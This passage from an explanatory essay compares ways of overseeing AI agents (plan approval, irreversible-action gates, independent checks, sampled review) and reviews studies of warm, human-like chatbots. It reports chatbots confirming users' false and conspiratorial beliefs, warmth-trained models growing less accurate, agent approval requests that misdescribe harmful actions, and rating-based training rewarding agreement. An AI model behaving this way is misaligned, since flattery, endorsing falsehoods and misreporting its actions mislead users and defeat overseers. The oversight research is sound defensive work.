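Mitchell and colleagues don't defend constant approval either. Their proposals include automated checks before human review, limits on what an agent may do without asking, and reviewing related actions together. The disagreement is over how well people judge the remaining requests once the routine ones stop. If fatigue is the main problem, someone who gets three requests a day should judge each one more carefully. But if the main problem is losing track of the agent's work, that person may understand the requests less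 well than someone who has followed every step. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this because it didn't test how people judge rare requests.

### Designs for approving an agent's work

The hospital analyst could oversee the agent in several ways, and could combine them.

| Design | What the overseer sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | "Compare 2024 with 2026, leaving out patients without a treatment time" | Choices that come up only once the agent has opened the data |
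| Ask only before irreversible actions | One request, before the report goes to the hospital's board | Choices of method, which someone can always change later |
| Provide information independent of the agent | "This command deletes 4,212 records. Last backup: three days ago", generated by the database | Whether deleting the records is a good idea |
| Show rival options | The result with and without the patients who have no treatment time | Choices that nobody recognised as choices |
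| Review a sample | One finished analysis in 20, which a colleague repeats from the original records | Problems in the other 19 |

#### Plans

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, made before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which Claude Code shows the user its whole plan to edit and approve, and the user can still intervene later. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests they think harder about plans. Many of the plan rejections are probably requests for a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

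An agent may also run more versions of an analysis than it planned. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, every Claude Code run produced more versions than its plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. The human teams produced 1.8 times as many as planned. Extra versions are often harmless, but they give the agent more results to choose from when it writes the conclusion. The analyst should therefore ask for a list of every departure from the plan.

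#### Irreversible actions

Agents could make far fewer requests if they asked for approval only before irreversible actions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, according to Cosmic's account. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests. The logic is the same as for the loan review threshold, because an action that nobody can undo is worth checking even when a mistake is unlikely.

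The design depends on recognising which actions are irreversible. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup, but a sent email usually can't be taken back. The hospital can further reduce approval requests by keeping backups and having the agent save emails as drafts. It may also want approval for reversible actions that affect other people. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each of the agent's actions on work that involves other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

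None of the four analytical choices in the farming trial would have triggered a request under this design, because an analyst can always rerun the analysis. The cooperative's decision to end the service, though, might be much harder to reverse.

#### Independent information

An agent's request for approval can be incomplete or wrong in the same way as the action it describes. If the agent has mistaken real patients for duplicates, its request will probably read "Remove duplicate records", and the analyst will have no reason to refuse. A count of the affected records taken directly from the database might reveal the mistake, for example if the analyst expected 40 duplicates and sees 4,212.

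The same applies to the final report, which Mitchell and colleagues propose checking against the log of what the agent did. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that someone who delegates data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible. Ordinary software can list the files and rerun the code. Giving the user the complete log would be less useful, because hardly anyone would read thousands of lines.

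#### Rival options

For choices with no right answer, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each side or ask for the user's view first. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial tested none of these remedies, and asking people to judge first has had mixed results in medicine.

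Showing results may work better than showing arguments, because an agent can run the alternatives with little effort. Four choices with two options each make 16 combinations. If the gain in the farming analysis is above 4% in all 16, the choices hardly matter and the analyst can recommend expanding the service. If it is above 4% in only nine, the board should know that the recommendation depends on how the analyst measured productivity. The analyst should decide beforehand how to treat a split result, because it is otherwise easy to pick the combinations that support a conclusion.

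Not every choice needs this treatment. A real analysis may involve dozens of choices, and a person who has to consider 40 pairs of options will soon tire of them too. The agent could test every choice and show the analyst only those that change the recommendation.

#### Samples

Reviewing a sample allows a much deeper check than approving every step. A colleague who repeats one analysis in 20 from the original records has time to discover that the agent dropped a tenth of the patients. The colleague should choose methods before seeing the agent's choices, preferably without using the same agent.

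Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors for overseers to catch, and suggest that an overseer who misses one should get a break, a different task or more training. They would track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse in performance reviews, and people who know they are timed may just wait before clicking "approve".

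Reviewers should also compare choices across the sample. KIberblick points out that reviewers who look only for mistakes will miss an agent's influence on choices where neither option is wrong. If 45 of 50 analyses use the same measure of productivity, each may be sound, but the organisation should find out whether its analysts chose that measure for a reason.

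## When users treat the system as a person

An agent can sway experts who regard it as a tool. People who regard a chatbot as a friend may also trust its advice because they think it knows them and cares what happens to them.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her chest pain every evening, and after a week it replies in a gentle voice, "I've been thinking about what you told me, and I'm not worried." If a doctor said this, it would mean the doctor had gone back over her case and felt responsible for it. But the chatbot did nothing between conversations, may have no record of the earlier evenings, and won't call if she stops writing. If she cancels an appointment because of that reply, she has misread the output as badly as the doctor who read 80% as the severity of an illness. NIST's definition of human-AI configuration covers both this kind of anthropomorphizing and emotional entanglement.

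*Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle describes chatbots as offering "pretend empathy", and that parents told researchers their children were convinced a person was inside the phone or computer. Adults rarely believe this, but a chatbot's style can still mislead them about what it knows.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one with cold, formal replies to one with warm replies that encouraged a relationship. The warm versions produced jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Only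 some of the models had access to a participant's earlier conversations.

Even when the model had no such access, people rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised on a 100-point scale. A user with that impression might not mention a drug allergy, assuming the chatbot already knows. The warm versions also moved people 14 points from seeing the AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend, and 5 points towards believing AI is conscious. On average, people still saw it more as a tool than a friend, and most didn't believe AI is conscious.

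*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 people in which a more human-like chatbot seemed more human but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. Repeated conversations may explain why Kirk and colleagues got a different result for consciousness, since they found no detectable change in people who had only one conversation.

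### Which beliefs change decisions

Thanking a chatbot is harmless, and so are many beliefs about it. A belief becomes risky when it leads someone to do something different.

| What the user does or believes | What could change as a result |
|---|---|
| Says "please" and "goodbye" | Nothing important |
| Thinks the chatbot may have feelings | Perhaps how long the user stays, but not necessarily whose advice they take |
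| Thinks it remembers an allergy from last month | The user doesn't mention the allergy again |
| Thinks it will alert someone in an emergency | The user doesn't call for help |
| Thinks it knows the user's partner | The user ends the relationship on the strength of a one-sided account |

When people decide whether to take a chatbot's factual advice, belief in its feelings seems to matter less than belief in its intelligence. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable they thought it was of 20 mental states, such as planning and happiness. The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answers.

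People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice more often. Those who attributed more feelings to it followed its advice slightly less, and there was strong evidence against a positive link between believing it was conscious and following its advice. But people who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, so a trust questionnaire would have misrepresented their behaviour. The result may not extend to advice about a divorce, where a user might care much more whether the adviser understands feelings.

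### A warm tone and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's tone and measured whether people accepted its errors. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each person used either a neutral or a warm chatbot, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional language. Participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot.

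When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more than the neutral one. The estimate implies that someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. People's accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, which is possible because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

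The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to accept any answer, rather than worse at spotting errors. The evidence is fairly weak because the researchers ran many tests and the effect on wrong answers was only moderately clear (p = 0.030). Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so a colder one might have produced a larger difference.

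Although participants had a search button, 63 of them visited no ordinary websites for any of the six questions, while 82 visited them for all six. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these sites. Tone had no detectable effect on checking.

Warmth can also make the answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to respond more warmly, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models also endorsed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Newer models may avoid this tradeoff, but where it occurs, the higher error rate and users' greater acceptance of errors would multiply. If a neutral chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and users accept half of those, they accept 5 wrong answers. If a warm one gets 20 wrong and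 users accept 67% of those, they accept about 13.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a chatbot's form affects loneliness and dependence. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

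The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. With roughly 330 people per mode, though, the trial could easily have missed a difference smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, so it doesn't rule out harm from an engaging voice. Every condition also involved a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it, but this too is only a correlation.

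Kirk and colleagues did find that style affects attachment, perhaps because their versions differed more. People with warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in future AI companionship. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, while the warmest put people off. A company could therefore increase attachment by making a very warm chatbot slightly less warm.

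After a month, the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to talk about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to talk about politics. A comparison with people in a separate trial, who had only one conversation, suggests that the political conversations helped, not that the emotional ones did harm, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

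### Distorted beliefs and actions in real conversations

Trials with general samples can miss rare but serious cases. To look for them, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a third group, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

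Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They looked separately for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| | What creates the potential | What counts as severe | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI could lead the user to a false view of reality | It confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 0.048% |
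| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user does this systematically | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves value-laden decisions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

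In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that ordinary events, such as technical glitches, proved that people were conspiring against them. Other users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it, though this doesn't show that attachment caused the harm.

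These rates are rough. A Claude model classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so calling a moderate case severe still counted as agreement. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

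In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. If a man asks whether his colleague's silence proves she despises him and the chatbot says yes, he may well give the answer a thumbs-up, because it confirms what he wanted confirmed and he has no reason to think it is wrong.

Ratings of cases where distortion seemed to have happened support this explanation. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones, often because they noticed and regretted it. However, the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. Some users may also want to leave a decision to someone else. In either case, a company that trains a chatbot on such ratings risks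 rewarding it for agreeing with false beliefs.

### The case for companionship

Attachment to a chatbot isn't harmful in itself. Few would call attachment to a pet or fictional character a disorder. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but did not find that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or addiction. Use becomes problematic when someone loses control of it, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite real harm, and wanting reassurance from a chatbot after a bad day involves none of these.

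Many users also report benefits. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, a companion app, in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the app. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that Replika made them less lonely, but feeling supported may matter to people who have little support elsewhere. Almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help, according to *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026).

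Randomized evidence doesn't support the strongest hopes or fears about companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported more desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots replaced human company.

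A friendly style may also help people use a chatbot well. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with the warm versions. That is a privacy risk, but it could help with medical questions, where users often leave out symptoms. But participants didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and much of the versions' initial appeal wore off within a month.

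Attachment also gives a company power over its users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Such a change can hurt them even if the companion has never given them bad advice.

### What a designer can check

Designers can find out what users believe about a system by giving them the same kind of comprehension test used for any other output. The right answers depend on the product, since some chatbots keep notes between conversations and others don't.

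| Question | Answer that reveals a problem |
|---|---|
| "What does the chatbot know about you when you start a new conversation?" | "Everything I've ever told it", when it keeps only a short summary |
| "You mentioned an allergy last month. Would you mention it again today?" | "No, it knows" |
| "If you told it you were in danger, who would find out?" | "It would call someone", when it can't |
| "It says your sister is manipulating you. What is that based on?" | "It understands her", when it has heard only the user's side |
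| "It promised to check on you tomorrow. What will happen?" | "It will message me", when it can't start a conversation |

The designer could ask users how good they think the chatbot is at the tasks they use it for, and compare their answers with its real performance. Asking whether they think it is conscious would be less useful for predicting whether they follow its factual advice.

It is harder to tell whether users have stopped consulting other people. The patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe suggest some warning signs:

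- The user asks what to do before nearly every decision and returns for the next instruction.
- The user sends the chatbot's wording to other people unchanged, even in personal matters.
- The user says that only the chatbot understands, or dismisses family, friends or a therapist as no help.
- The user becomes distressed about message limits or about losing a conversation.

None of these proves that someone is isolated. Only about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence showed signs that the user's other support had collapsed, and most users still had some. A person who says "you're the only one who understands" may have spoken to friends that day.

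The designer could therefore ask volunteers every month, "Who else did you talk to about your last big decision?" A user who named a sister and a colleague in January but nobody in June may have begun to rely on the chatbot alone. The answer matters most for people who already had few others to ask. In a Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, described in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with small social circles. This is again a correlation, so the designer would have to compare different versions of the chatbot to learn whether its style makes people consult others less.
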